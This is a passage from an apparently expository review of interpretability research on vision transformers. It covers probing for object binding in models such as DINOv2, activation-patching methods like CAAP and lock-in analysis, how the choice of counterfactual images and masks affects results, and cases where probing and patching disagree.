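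The low score for MAE also depends on the images. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained the same kind of quadratic probe on artificial pictures containing two blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart. The blobs have the same colour, texture and shape, so resemblance is of little help in telling them apart. On these pictures MAE had the highest accuracy of seven models, at 99.0 percent, compared with 98.7 for DINOv2 and a majority baseline of 50.1. Scrambling the blobs' patches, which breaks up the outlines, lowered accuracy to 87.3 percent for MAE and 87.2 for DINOv2. Continuous outlines therefore contribute to the signal, but most of the accuracy above baseline remains without them, which Tartaglini and Lepori attribute to other cues such as proximity. MAE's tokens evidently contain what a probe needs to separate simple shapes. On ADE20K, they may lack the class information that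 makes a dog easy to separate from a sofa.

### Binding features to objects

IsSameObject concerns which patches go together. Binding can also mean knowing which features go together, for example that a scene contains a red square and a blue circle and not a blue square and a red circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure this in bits. If $O$ lists which objects are present and $Z$ is the representation, the share of the uncertainty about the objects that $Z$ resolves is

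$$\beta = 1 - \frac{H(O \mid Z)}{H(O)}$$

where $H$ is entropy, and the loss of a trained probe serves as the estimate of $H(O \mid Z)$. Their test images each held 18 coloured shapes, drawn from 64 possible combinations of colour and shape, for an uncertainty of 39.9 bits. From the CLS token of DINOv2-Large, a linear probe resolved 14.3 percent of it, a quadratic probe 44.9 and a four-layer network 48.5. Once they subtracted what follows from knowing which colours and shapes occur at all, the linear probe was left with 0.8 percent and the quadratic one with 37.9. A linear reading of the CLS token recovers the ingredients of the scene but hardly anything about how they combine.

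A probe that could attend over all the patch tokens resolved 92.2 percent. The shapes in these images don't overlap, so the probe can find the red square's patches and read both features there. Consistent with this, its attention almost always peaked on the target object. The high figure may reflect features sharing a location more than the model joining distant parts. Huang and colleagues also caution that their probes measure decodable information, which the model may not use.

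### From instances to classes

A probe could decide most pairs in ADE20K by recognising classes, since a patch of car and a patch of road are never the same object. To test whether this explains the result, Li and colleagues trained a probe to give each patch a probability distribution over classes and scored each pair by the overlap of its two distributions. This probe did worse than the quadratic probe, as did a version that used object identities instead of classes. They conclude that the tokens contain cues to object identity that are finer than class. But reducing each token to a distribution over fixed labels also discards information, so the quadratic probe's advantage may not come from identity alone.

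A more direct test used an image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as car paint and boat hull. In the middle layers, it grouped the patches of each vehicle. Towards the final layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object. In a simpler scene with two identical cars and a boat, the scores for pairs of patches with one on each car stayed near 0 before layer 12, then rose, and by the last layer many were close to 1.

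Position probably explains some of this. Li and colleagues prove that if two patches have the same pixels and the same position vector, attention gives them the same output. A model can therefore tell the patches of two identical cars apart only by their positions. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict each patch's coordinates, and the error jumped at layer 21. They interpret this to mean that the network uses position to separate objects and later discards it, because DINO training rewards outputs that don't depend on where an object is in the frame.

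By this argument, proximity is more than a nuisance variable, because a representation of which car is which has to be built from location, at least when the cars are identical. The argument also weakens another result from Li and colleagues. In an image with four copies of one car, they subtracted the first car's tokens from the corresponding tokens of each of the others, and the differences formed three separate clusters along the first three principal components. They interpreted the clusters as object-level representations in a low-dimensional space. But for any two copies, corresponding patches are always separated by the same displacement, so a code for position alone could produce similar clusters.

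Accuracy on ADE20K, the headline figure, peaks at layer 18, well after the representations of the two identical cars have started to merge. Few pairs of patches in ordinary scenes involve identical objects, so a layer's average accuracy can rise even as it gets worse at telling identical objects apart.

### Shuffling the binding component

None of this shows that the model uses the signal. Li and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that it does. First, using the image with two identical cars, they correlated the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next and found coefficients of 0.163 and 0.201 in middle layers. They take this to mean that the signal guides attention. But a correlation of 0.2 means that the scores and weights share 4 percent of their variance, and both might depend on patches having similar texture or being close together.

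Their other evidence is an intervention at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They assume that each token $h$ is the sum of a feature part $f$ and a binding part $b$, and use the trained probe's matrix to extract $b$. They then shuffle the binding parts among the patches of an image and leave the rest of each token in place, so a wing patch might get the binding part of a sky patch. To measure the effect, they retrain linear heads for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every patch, and instance segmentation, which must also separate objects of the same class. They also compute the DINO loss, the mismatch between student and teacher outputs that pretraining minimises, using the pretrained model as both student and teacher.

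A companion test moves the binding parts in the other direction. Using the annotators' outlines, it mixes each patch's binding part $b_i$ with $\bar b$, the average binding part of all patches on the same object:

$$b_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha\, b_i + (1-\alpha)\,\bar b$$

With $\alpha = 1$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = 0$ every patch of an object gets the same vector.

| | Unaltered | Half shuffled | All shuffled | Injected, α = 0.5 | Injected, α = 0 |
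|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation (%) | 44.14 | 41.03 | 39.20 | 44.91 | 43.59 |
| Instance segmentation (%) | 35.14 | 31.39 | 28.19 | 36.37 | 37.02 |
| DINO loss | 0.6182 | 0.6591 | 0.6749 | – | – |

Shuffling everything lowers semantic segmentation performance by 4.9 points and instance segmentation performance by 7.0, and raises the DINO loss by about 9 percent. The heads were retrained on the altered tokens, so the drops can't come merely from using heads trained on the original tokens. The altered tokens must hold less information that a linear head can use.

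The drop of almost 5 points may not come from losing object identity. Semantic segmentation doesn't require telling one goldfinch from the other, so the drop suggests that the shuffled part also contained class, probably because directions that separate cars from roads would have helped the probe. The shuffled part may have contained position too. A token that combines a wing's features with the sky's binding part is also probably unlike anything the later layers normally receive, which could itself have lowered the score.

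Li and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to shuffle a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Without it, we can't tell whether the drop comes from losing the probed information or from scrambling that much of a token. If random subspaces did similar damage, the drop would not be specific evidence about binding. Even if they did much less, the probed subspace might matter more than an arbitrary one because of the class information in it.

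Research on language models shows that this is a practical worry. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the strategy of removing a decodable property and measuring the change in behaviour. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared several removal methods. With an older method, INLP, removing random directions hurt the main task more than removing the property did in two of three cases. This did not happen with two more precise methods. A control also needs more than one random draw, because *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found so much variation between random directions that a single draw could, by chance, make a feature look irrelevant. A good control would also match the size of the change, which a later section discusses for ablation in general.

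Swapping only between objects of the same class would be an even more specific test. Exchanging the binding components of the two goldfinches should make them harder to separate as instances but leave the label "goldfinch" mostly intact. If instance separation and classification both got worse, the component would be carrying something other than instance identity.

The injection test has a different problem, which is that it supplies much of the answer to the segmentation task. Computing the averages requires knowing which patches belong to each object. Once all patches of a bird share a vector, a retrained head can use it to group them, whether or not the original network relied on that part of the token. Averaging over an object also reduces noise, which could help in a random subspace too. Even with this information, instance segmentation improves by only 1.9 points, and full injection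 slightly lowers the semantic score.

Li and colleagues write that the evidence "falls short of demonstrating a causal link to downstream task performance", which is more modest than the abstract's statement that the signal "actively guides attention".

Tartaglini and Lepori did include a random comparison, but for a narrower question. They identified attention heads that respond to continuous outlines and replaced the outputs of the top five with their averages. Then they measured how much worse the binding probe did on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. For each layer, they repeated this with 20 random sets of heads, matched for how many came from each earlier layer. Replacing the continuity heads' outputs usually had a more selective effect than replacing those of random heads in at least one layer per model. They call this result positive but preliminary. It is evidence about how the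 network produces the decodable signal, but because the experiment measured the probe's accuracy, it doesn't show whether anything else in the model uses that signal.

### How the signal fades with distance

Singal, in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, asks what an accuracy of 90 percent consists of, since a probe can score well just by linking neighbours. He trained probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, and then looked only at same-object pairs, grouped by how far apart the patches were and how large the object was. These are the average binding probabilities at layer 6 of DINOv3-Large on ADE20K, with distance and object size measured in patches:

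| Distance | Object size 8–16 | Size 16–32 | Size 32–64 | Size 64+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 22–32 | – | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Distance changes down the columns and object size changes across the rows, with the other held roughly fixed. Distance clearly affects accuracy more than size does. Accuracy on same-object pairs falls from 97.5 percent for the smallest objects to 61.6 percent for the largest, which Singal attributes mainly to large objects containing more distant pairs.

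He describes the decline with the formula

$$P(\text{same}\mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

The length $\lambda$ sets how quickly the local part fades, and $c$ is the floor that remains at long range. On COCO, another set of photographs with outlined objects, the same model gave $\lambda \approx 5.5$ patches and $c \approx 0.43$. Singal gives no value for $a$, but the measured probabilities imply one. The nearest pairs had a binding probability of 0.69. If they were about 1.5 patches apart, then $a \approx (0.69-0.43)/e^{-1.5/5.5} \approx 0.34$. For two patches of the same object that lie ten patches apart,

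$$P \approx 0.34\,e^{-10/5.5} + 0.43 \approx 0.06 + 0.43 = 0.49$$

At that distance, what remains is almost entirely the floor. The same calculation gives 0.45 at fifteen patches, close to the 0.44 Singal measured beyond that distance.

The decline appeared with all three kinds of probe he tried, although in DINOv3 the drop from near to far pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 depending on the probe. CLIP showed the same pattern on COCO. The MAE probe was near chance at the one layer tested, so there was no pattern to fit. Singal treats the local decline as expected, because neighbouring patches have similar features, and gives more weight to the floor.

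The floor of 0.43 is hard to interpret without the probabilities for different-object pairs at the same distance, because a probe trained on balanced pairs may output something near 0.5 when the patches give no evidence either way. Singal's results on different-object pairs are better evidence. His probes were less accurate at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes, by 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. *CoViT* (2026) also describes confusion between objects of the same category as a common failure of vision transformers, and proposes a training method to reduce it.

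Objects of the same class might also tend to be closer together or larger, which would produce a gap unrelated to class itself. To control for distance, Singal sorted the pairs into distance bins, computed the gap within each bin and averaged the results, weighted by bin. The gap was 12.6 points after matching on distance and 13.1 after matching on object size. Partly hidden objects had also seemed to bind 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones, but they tended to be larger, and matching on size reduced the difference to about a point or less. Since matching can evidently remove a spurious effect, the class gap is more credible for having survived it.

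The cosine baseline addresses another explanation, that two birds of one species simply have similar tokens. It computes

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x^{\top}y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

and calls the patches one object if the value exceeds a tuned threshold. This classifier had a same-class gap too, of 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, about half the trained probe's or less. Singal concludes that the probe reads a relation beyond raw similarity. A less ambitious explanation is also available. Cosine similarity weighs every direction by its size in the tokens, whereas training lets a probe pick the directions that best separate the pairs it was given. If most of its different-object pairs also differed in class, it would have learned to rely on class, and would then make more mistakes when class was no help.

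Singal's results also conflict with the late shift toward grouping by class seen in the image of red cars. In DINOv2, the same-class gap, matched on size, was 6.7 points a quarter of the way through the network, 13.5 halfway through, 6.8 at three quarters and 4.0 at the end. If late layers grouped objects mainly by class, the gap should have grown. He calls this analysis exploratory because it covers only four layers per model, and the red-car result comes from a couple of constructed images. Neither is enough to establish where in the network class becomes the main basis for grouping, if it does.

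### Identity without the easier cues

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) removes the main shortcuts, which are category, distance and direction. Both patches in a pair come from the same image and lie on foreground objects of the same category, either on one object or on two. For every offset between patches, such as four columns to the right, the test includes equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. The score is AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair ranks above a random different-object pair, with 0.5 as chance. On same-category pairs from COCO, proximity alone reached 0.79 without offset matching and fell to chance with it.

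An accuracy of 90.2 percent on unmatched pairs is therefore a poor measure of how well DINOv2 represents identity, because the probe could use class for many pairs and distance for many of the rest. The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that patch tokens contain information about which patches go together. A quadratic probe reads this information better than a linear one, and the information is strongest at short range and least reliable between objects of the same class. Li and colleagues' intervention also shows that the subspace their probe found contains something useful for segmentation, but it doesn't establish that this is object identity.

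The most suggestive evidence about whether the models use instance information comes from their attention heads. *Objects as Addresses* tested eight pretrained ViT-B models and found that queries and keys preserve instance membership better than values do, while values better preserve category. Queries and keys determine which patches exchange information, so they would have to carry the instance signal if attention used it to keep the parts of one bird together. This result suggests more strongly than a correlation of 0.2 does that binding guides attention, but it still shows only that the information can be decoded. A causal test would change the instance information in the queries or keys and check whether attention moves to the other bird.

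## Patching: moving internal states from one image to another

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from its run on one image into its run on another. This can test whether the model uses the information a probe decodes.

### The procedure

A patching experiment needs a source image, a target image and a layer $l$. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on the source image and store its tokens after layer $l$.
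2. Run the model on the target image up to layer $l$ and replace selected tokens with the stored ones from the same positions.
3. Run the remaining layers as usual and compare the output with the outputs of the two unaltered runs.

Let $h_l(x)$ be the tokens of image $x$ after layer $l$, and let $M$ be a mask that is 1 for the tokens to replace and 0 for the rest. The patched state and the resulting class scores are

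$$\tilde h_l = (1-M)\odot h_l(x_{\text{target}}) + M\odot h_l(x_{\text{source}}), \qquad \tilde z = f_{>l}(\tilde h_l)$$

where $f_{>l}$ stands for the layers after $l$. If $M$ is 1 for every token, the output is exactly the source image's output, whatever the layer and whatever the model has learned. Only experiments that replace part of the state are informative. The same procedure works for a single module's output.

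Patching can run in two directions. In the corrupting direction, the target is the original photograph and the source is a changed version of it, so the patch may destroy the original answer. In the restoring direction, the source and target are swapped, so the patch may bring the original answer back. The two directions can give different results when two tokens both hold the species. If the model needs only one of them, corrupting either token leaves the answer intact, and restoring either one brings it back. If the model needs both, corrupting one destroys the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

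How successful a patch appears also depends on the measure. Suppose the goldfinch photograph gets a goldfinch logit of 8 and a warbler logit of 2, while the warbler photograph gets 2 and 6. After a patch from the goldfinch photograph into the warbler run, the logits are 5 and 4. The logit difference, goldfinch minus warbler, has risen from −4 to 1. It is 6 in the unaltered goldfinch run, so the patch recovered 5 of 10 points, or half of the effect. If these are the only two classes, the patch recovered about 73 percent of the gap in the goldfinch probability. This pair counts as a complete success in the flip rate, the share of image pairs for which the answer changes as predicted.

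Each measure also has a weakness. Probabilities change little when the model is confident, and a flip rate doesn't count changes too small to alter the answer. A recovered fraction becomes unstable when the two unaltered runs barely differ, because its denominator is that difference. Some researchers track only the correct answer's logit, which can rise along with every other logit without affecting the prediction.

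### Swapping the colour or shape of one object

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) used patching to study how vision transformers judge whether two objects are the same. Their images show simple objects on a white background, with 16 possible shapes and 16 possible colours. In the discrimination task, two objects count as the same only if both shape and colour match. The harder task, relational match-to-sample, shows two pairs of objects. The answer is "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, so the model has to compare the results of two comparisons.

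Each object filled exactly four patches, so it was clear which tokens to replace. The researchers randomly varied the colour of each object's pixels around its nominal colour, so that a model couldn't solve the task by comparing single pixels. They took ViT-B models that had been pretrained in different ways, including one trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and fine-tuned them on 6,400 images per task. They also tested the discrimination models, without further training, on photorealistic renderings of objects on a table, where chance accuracy is 50 percent.

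| Pretraining | Pretraining images (millions) | Discrimination (%) | Photorealistic discrimination (%) | Match-to-sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3 | 93.9 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5 | 48.0 | 98.2 |
| Supervised | 14.2 | 97.5 | 53.0 | 89.3 |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6 | 50.9 | 87.7 |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0 | 52.4 | 93.4 |
| None | – | 80.5 | 49.9 | 50.1 |

To find out how the successful models represent objects, Lepori and colleagues tried to replace one property and leave the other in place. Colour need not occupy particular coordinates of a token, so they used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions to swap. It learns a rotation matrix $R$ and a vector $m$ of zeros and ones:

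$$\tilde h = R^{\top}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{target}} + m\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

The rotation expresses the token in new coordinates, $m$ selects the ones to copy from the source, and $R^{\top}$ rotates the result back. Training adjusts $R$ and $m$ until the swap produces the answer it should. The researchers trained $R$ and $m$ separately for colour and shape at every layer and tested them on new images.

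The researchers chose source images so that the swap couldn't succeed by copying the source's overall answer. Suppose the target shows a red star and a blue star, so the correct answer is "different". The source also shows two different objects, one of them blue. Copying only the blue object's colour into the red star should change the answer to "same", while copying the source's overall answer would leave it as "different". During training, the researchers also shuffled the four source tokens, so the swap had to rely on information about the whole object that was present in all four patches.

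In CLIP, the swaps worked for both colour and shape in the early layers, so the model represented the two separately enough to change one without the other. DINOv2 gave similar results, and the remaining models showed the pattern less strongly. From layer 5 of CLIP (counting from 0), success was at chance or worse. Success can fall below chance because a swap in the discrimination task succeeds only if it changes the answer. A swap with no effect therefore scores close to zero, while one that randomises the answer scores about 50 percent.

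As a control, Lepori and colleagues copied from the wrong object in the source image. This did no better than chance, so the swap depended on what the particular source object looked like. The subspace was still found by optimisation, though, and such searches can find directions that influence the output but play no part in the model's normal computation, as a later section explains.

### Two stages, and what the second one compares

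The attention patterns suggest why the swaps stopped working. Lepori and colleagues measured attention from the objects' tokens in 1,000 images. In the CLIP model, attention within an object peaked at layer 3. Attention between the two objects peaked at layer 6 in the discrimination task. In match-to-sample, it peaked at layer 5, followed by a peak in attention between the pairs. After layer 6, nearly all attention from the objects' tokens went to background tokens. Lepori and colleagues call the early layers a perceptual stage, in which the model forms a representation of each object, and the later layers a relational stage, in which it compares them.

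On this account, changing an object's colour after the comparison is too late to affect the model's answer, which may already be stored in tokens that the swap leaves untouched. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the background tokens act as registers.

They also tested what the relational stage can compare. They inserted vectors that the model had never produced into the colour or shape subspace of both objects. The two objects received either the same vector, which should give "same", or different ones. Sums of two real colour or shape vectors worked best, followed by averages of two real ones. Vectors with each number drawn from its own realistic distribution had limited success, and vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution had none. The comparison therefore extends beyond the colours and shapes in the training set. The failures are harder to interpret. The comparison might be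 limited to familiar kinds of content, or the inserted vectors might have disturbed the model, since a standard normal vector may have the wrong size or differ from real activations in other ways.

In the match-to-sample task, the researchers could also test the model's intermediate judgement of whether each pair matched. A linear probe could decode this judgement almost perfectly from about layer 5 to the end of the network. The researchers then added the probe's direction for "different" to the tokens of a matching pair. At layer 5, this reliably made the model treat the pair as different. It failed in deeper layers, even though the probe still worked there. Adding the direction for the judgement the pair already had did little, so general damage is unlikely to explain the effect at layer 5. The next section describes a similar mismatch between probing and patching in models that count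 objects.

Models can solve discrimination, the simpler task, without two separate stages. DINO and MAE scored 95.6 and 98.0 percent on it, although local and global attention were mixed throughout both networks. DINOv2 showed both stages on the photorealistic images but still scored at chance, so the stages don't guarantee a correct answer. Lepori and colleagues think the amount of pretraining data matters more than the objective, but their models differ in both, so the comparison can't separate the two.

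They did show that this kind of structure can help. They trained models from scratch on images with only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour. One training penalty encouraged the models to encode shape and colour separately, and another encouraged attention to move from within objects to between them. On discrimination, either penalty alone raised test accuracy from 76.5 percent to about 94. On match-to-sample, the penalties gave 54.4 and 50.1 percent separately and 94.1 percent together, so a model can evidently fail at either stage.

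Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) later found a similar change in attention in ordinary classifiers. In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, they measured attention in four ViT-L models, including CLIP and DINOv2, on ImageNet photographs. Attention between tokens of the same object, relative to attention to other tokens, grew in the early layers and peaked around the middle. Attention from objects to the background then increased. The sequence therefore isn't limited to coloured shapes or to training on same-different judgements, although attention weights alone don't show what information moved.

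### When the original location stops controlling the answer

If information moves between tokens, patching only the tokens where it entered should stop having an effect at some depth. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) traced this loss in classifiers that rely on misleading visual cues. One of its two main datasets, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In training, 95 percent of the birds appear on the background that matches their type, so a classifier learns to use the background. The other, UrbanCars, adds two cues to pictures of cars, the background and a second object.

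For each image $x$, Wang and Lu made a matched image $x^-$ without the cue by swapping the background for one of the opposite type or removing the second object. They left the bird or car unchanged. They ran the model on both images and, at one layer at a time, replaced the tokens of $x$ at the cue's location with those from $x^-$, which is patching in the corrupting direction. They kept only pairs in which removing the cue from the image lowered the predicted class's logit by at least 0.5.

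They measured two things at every layer. Locality is the share of the total difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's original location. If $S$ is the set of tokens there, then

$$L_l = \frac{\sum_{u\in S}\lVert h_l(x)_u - h_l(x^-)_u\rVert_2}{\sum_{u}\lVert h_l(x)_u - h_l(x^-)_u\rVert_2}$$

The sum in the denominator covers all tokens, including CLS. Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect on the output that patching its original location can undo. With $z_c$ for the logit of the class predicted from the original image and $z_c^{(l)}$ for that logit after patching at layer $l$,

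$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^-)}$$

Suppose the logit for "waterbird" is 8 with a water background and 5 with a land background. Patching the background tokens at an early layer lowers it to 5.6, so

$$W = \frac{8-5.6}{8-5} = 0.8$$

The patch has undone 80 percent of what the background contributed. If the same patch at a later layer lowers the logit only to 7.7, then $W = 0.1$.

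Wang and Lu call it "lock-in" when $W$ stays at or below 0.2 for at least three consecutive layers. They count locality as having declined once it has stayed at or below half of its starting value for two layers. These are their results for ViT-B/16:

| | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with lock-in (%) | 93.1 | 89.4 |
| Median depth of lock-in (0 = input, 1 = last block) | 0.57 | 0.62 |
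| Middle half of lock-in depths | 0.50–0.65 | 0.54–0.71 |
| Locality declined first (%) | 88.5 | 82.9 |

The architecture fixes both ends of the withdrawability curve. Before the first block, the two runs differ almost only at the cue's location, so replacing those tokens reproduces the run without the cue and $W$ is about 1. After the last block, a classifier that reads only the CLS token ignores every patch token, so $W$ must be 0. Because $W$ has to decline, the informative result is how early it does so. On Waterbirds, the median corresponds to about block 7 of 12, which leaves five blocks in which the patch tokens could still influence CLS.

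One reported figure doesn't fit this reasoning. Across both datasets and both architectures, 6.8 percent of pairs supposedly stayed withdrawable through every layer. The other architecture, a convolutional network, had too few pairs without lock-in to account for all of them, so some must come from the vision transformer. That is impossible if its class scores depend on CLS alone. Either the classifier also uses patch tokens or some pairs were miscategorized.

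A withdrawability near zero means that the cue keeps almost all of its influence on the answer after the patch. At $W = 0$, the logit is still 8, the value it has when the cue is present. The patch failed to remove the cue's influence because the information had already reached other tokens. A researcher who patches the background at block 10 and finds no effect would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use the background. Wang and Lu conclude only that patching the original location is no longer enough to undo the cue's influence.

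The patching experiments leave out the CLS token, the most obvious place for the information to have gone. On Waterbirds, the cue is the background, which covers everything except the bird, so the information could only have moved to the CLS token or the bird's tokens. Patching each of these separately would show how the cue's influence divides between them.

The locality result is harder to interpret for backgrounds than for small objects. If the background covers 80 percent of the patches and the difference between the runs has spread evenly over all of them, locality is still about 0.8. It would fall to 0.5 only if the differences in the remaining tokens were about four times as large on average as those in the background. The percentages for which decline came first cover only pairs in which both declines occurred, so they don't describe every image.

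In one control, Wang and Lu exchanged a background for another of the same type. This didn't reproduce the pattern, so the pattern isn't merely a result of editing that much of the image. They also compared two ways of choosing the replacement background for 2,312 pairs. The depths of lock-in had a rank correlation of 0.79 and a median difference of 0.11 of the network's depth. Images that lock in early with one replacement therefore tend to do so with the other, but the exact layer for a single image depends on the replacement.

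They also trained a separate module to fill in what the tokens would have been without the cue, and applied it at every layer. In the vision transformer, this correction worked best at a layer before lock-in for 91.0 percent of Waterbirds pairs and 86.7 percent of UrbanCars pairs. If lock-in occurs at block 7, about 54 percent of the candidate layers come before it, so both rates are well above chance. Lock-in is therefore more than an arbitrary threshold on a curve, although the module changed the same location as the patches and would lose influence for the same architectural reason.

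### Choosing the second image

Swapping tokens that are identical in both runs has no effect, so the choice of second image determines what a patching experiment can detect. It also determines which explanations the experiment can rule out, because the patch transfers every difference that the replaced tokens carry. The table compares four common choices of second image.

| Second image | What stays constant | What a strong effect supports |
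|---|---|---|
| Original with Gaussian noise | The underlying scene, beneath noise that degrades all its properties | The activation helps the model recover from noise |
| Blank image | The model, but none of the scene | The inserted tokens are evidence for the class without the rest of the scene |
| Photograph matched on labelled properties | The other labelled properties, but not necessarily the background | The activation carries something that distinguishes the two photographs, possibly the labelled property |
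| Original with one local edit | Nearly everything outside the edited region | The activation carries the edited property or a side effect of the edit |

Izadi and colleagues use a blank image in their method, Causal Attribution via Activation Patching (CAAP), which maps the parts of a picture that support a class. For each patch $p$, they insert the source image's activations for that patch and its eight neighbours into a run on a blank image. They do this at every layer up to about two thirds of the network's depth, or layer 16 in a 24-layer model. If $S(p)$ is this set of nine tokens and $x_0$ is the blank image, the state at each of these layers is

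$$h_l(u) = \begin{cases} h_l(x)_u & u\in S(p)\\ h_l(x_0)_u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

for the patch tokens, while the CLS token develops from what it reads. The patch's score is the resulting class score. The other patch tokens keep the values they have for the blank image, so the inserted tokens can't influence CLS by first changing them.

Izadi and colleagues prefer this to deleting patches because several parts of an animal may provide the same evidence. Deleting one part would then have little effect even though the model uses all of them. To check their maps, they removed or revealed pixels in the order of their scores and tracked the class score. With a good map, the class score should fall quickly as pixels are removed and rise quickly as they are revealed. CAAP had the largest gap between these two measures in three of the four ViT-L models. In the supervised ViT-L, the gap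 was 30.8 points, compared with 22.8 for the best alternative. In DeiT3, a newer version of DeiT, another method did better, with 35.8 against CAAP's 33.3.

CAAP tests whether a few tokens are sufficient evidence for a class, not whether the model needs them when it processes the full photograph. It also tests tokens rather than the pixels at their positions. By the middle layers, a token from the sky may carry information about the goldfinch, and CAAP would then assign a high score to the sky. For the supervised ViT-L, the highest-scoring point was on the object in 73.4 percent of images. For DINOv2, the figure was only 41.4 percent, compared with 45.3 percent for the best competing method. The maps predicted the effect of removing or revealing pixels about equally well whether the blank image was white, black, noise or the average colour. However, every version combines tokens from a photograph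 with tokens from an empty scene, which no real image would produce.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, compared noise with matched photographs in BLIP and LLaVA, two vision-language models that answer questions about images. They paired a photograph of a puppy lying on grass with one of a goat lying on grass. They ran the model on the goat photograph, asked which animal it showed, and restored activations from the puppy run to see which ones brought back the answer "puppy". Other pairs differed in an object's state, such as whether a building was modern, or in a person's facial expression.

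With noise, only the last MLP layers seemed important. With matched pairs, earlier and middle layers did too. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the noise results unreliable, partly because research on language models had already found middle layers to be important. That is weak support, since no one has independently established which layers these models use for this task. Their third test is better evidence. They used an image generator to change one property of the original photograph, and the results were similar to those from matched pairs, even though the two methods change the content in quite different ways.

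The matched photographs can still differ in their backgrounds. Vilas and colleagues found that background tokens often contained enough information to identify the object's class, so a patch that restores "puppy" might carry information about the lawn as well as the animal. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that background differences matter little because vision transformers recognise objects in many contexts, and they cite Vilas and colleagues for support.

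Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, try to edit only the part of the photograph that a question concerns. For a question about a red car, one program outlines the car and another repaints it, perhaps in green. Similar edits change objects and relations between objects. The researchers inspected the edited images by hand and discarded about 10 percent because the edit had failed or had spread to other parts of the image. They then ran the model on each remaining edited image, replaced the affected tokens' states at one layer with those from the original run, and measured the increase in the correct answer's logit.

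In LLaVA and another vision-language model, InstructBLIP, restoring activations pointed to roughly layers 5 to 10 for objects and 9 to 15 for attributes and relations. Edited images support more specific conclusions than matched photographs, because turning a red car green changes little besides colour. The comparison between kinds of property is less secure, because replacing an object or changing a relation usually alters more of the picture than recolouring a surface, and the size of the change may contribute to the difference in depth. Wang and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it, which ensures there is an effect to recover but limits the results to images in which the edited property decided the answer.

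Both of these studies patched the layers where the models combine image and text, which come after the vision encoder, so their layer numbers don't show where a ViT represents colour or species. The same pairs of images would also work for patching inside the encoder, and editing a warbler into the goldfinch's place would come close to the contrast needed to test whether the encoder uses species.

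### Choosing which tokens to replace

Even with an ideal pair of images, the result depends on which tokens and layers the patch covers. In CAAP, replacing any of the larger neighbourhoods that Izadi and colleagues tried gave better maps than replacing a single token. They take this to mean that features spread to nearby tokens. When they extended the patch layer by layer from the start of the network, the maps improved up to the intermediate layers and then got worse, apparently because tokens in late layers carry so much information about the whole scene that they no longer represent a particular place.

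Similarly, when Wang and Lu enlarged the area around the cue, the patch kept its influence into later layers, although lock-in still occurred in most pairs. The depth at which patching a location stops working therefore depends partly on the mask. In the same-different experiments, too, the colour swaps covered only the objects' tokens. These swaps failed after layer 5, but a swap that included the background or CLS might have worked.

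A larger mask doesn't solve the problem, because an effect becomes less informative as the mask approaches the whole image. When it covers the whole image, the patch reproduces the source image's output but doesn't show where the model encodes it. One remedy is to compare the effect of patching the chosen tokens with that of patching an equal number from elsewhere in the image. Wang and Lu did this with five random sets per image pair and layer, none of which overlapped the cue. When the cue is a background that fills more than half of the image, too few tokens remain for such a set, so they omitted those pairs from this control.

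Dividing the tokens into groups avoids that difficulty. For the goldfinch photograph and an edited version with a warbler in its place, a researcher could patch the bird's tokens, the other image tokens and the CLS token separately at every layer, and then in pairs. If patching the bird's tokens changes the answer to warbler at block 3, but only patching CLS does so at block 10, the information has moved to CLS between those blocks. If patching two groups together changes the answer but patching any one group does not, the answer depends on both.

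## When probing and patching disagree

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang probed and patched the same vision transformer, layer by layer, while it counted simple shapes. The two methods often singled out different tokens. Patching some tokens had no effect on the answer even though a probe could decode the count from them, and patching others changed the answer even though a probe could decode little from them.

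### Counting black shapes

Huang and Chang fine-tuned a supervised ViT-B/32 to count from 1 to 10. The model divides an image into 32-pixel patches. Their images contain black squares that fill one patch and black rectangles that fill three patches in a row, so every patch is either completely black or empty. They generated 100 images for each count, trained on 750 of the 1,000 and tested on the rest. The model reached 100 percent accuracy on both sets.

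Huang and Chang's main patching example pairs an image of one square and one rectangle with a copy that lacks the rectangle. The model outputs 2 for the full image and 1 for the copy. They moved tokens between the two runs, one layer at a time, and tracked the logit for 2 minus the logit for 1.

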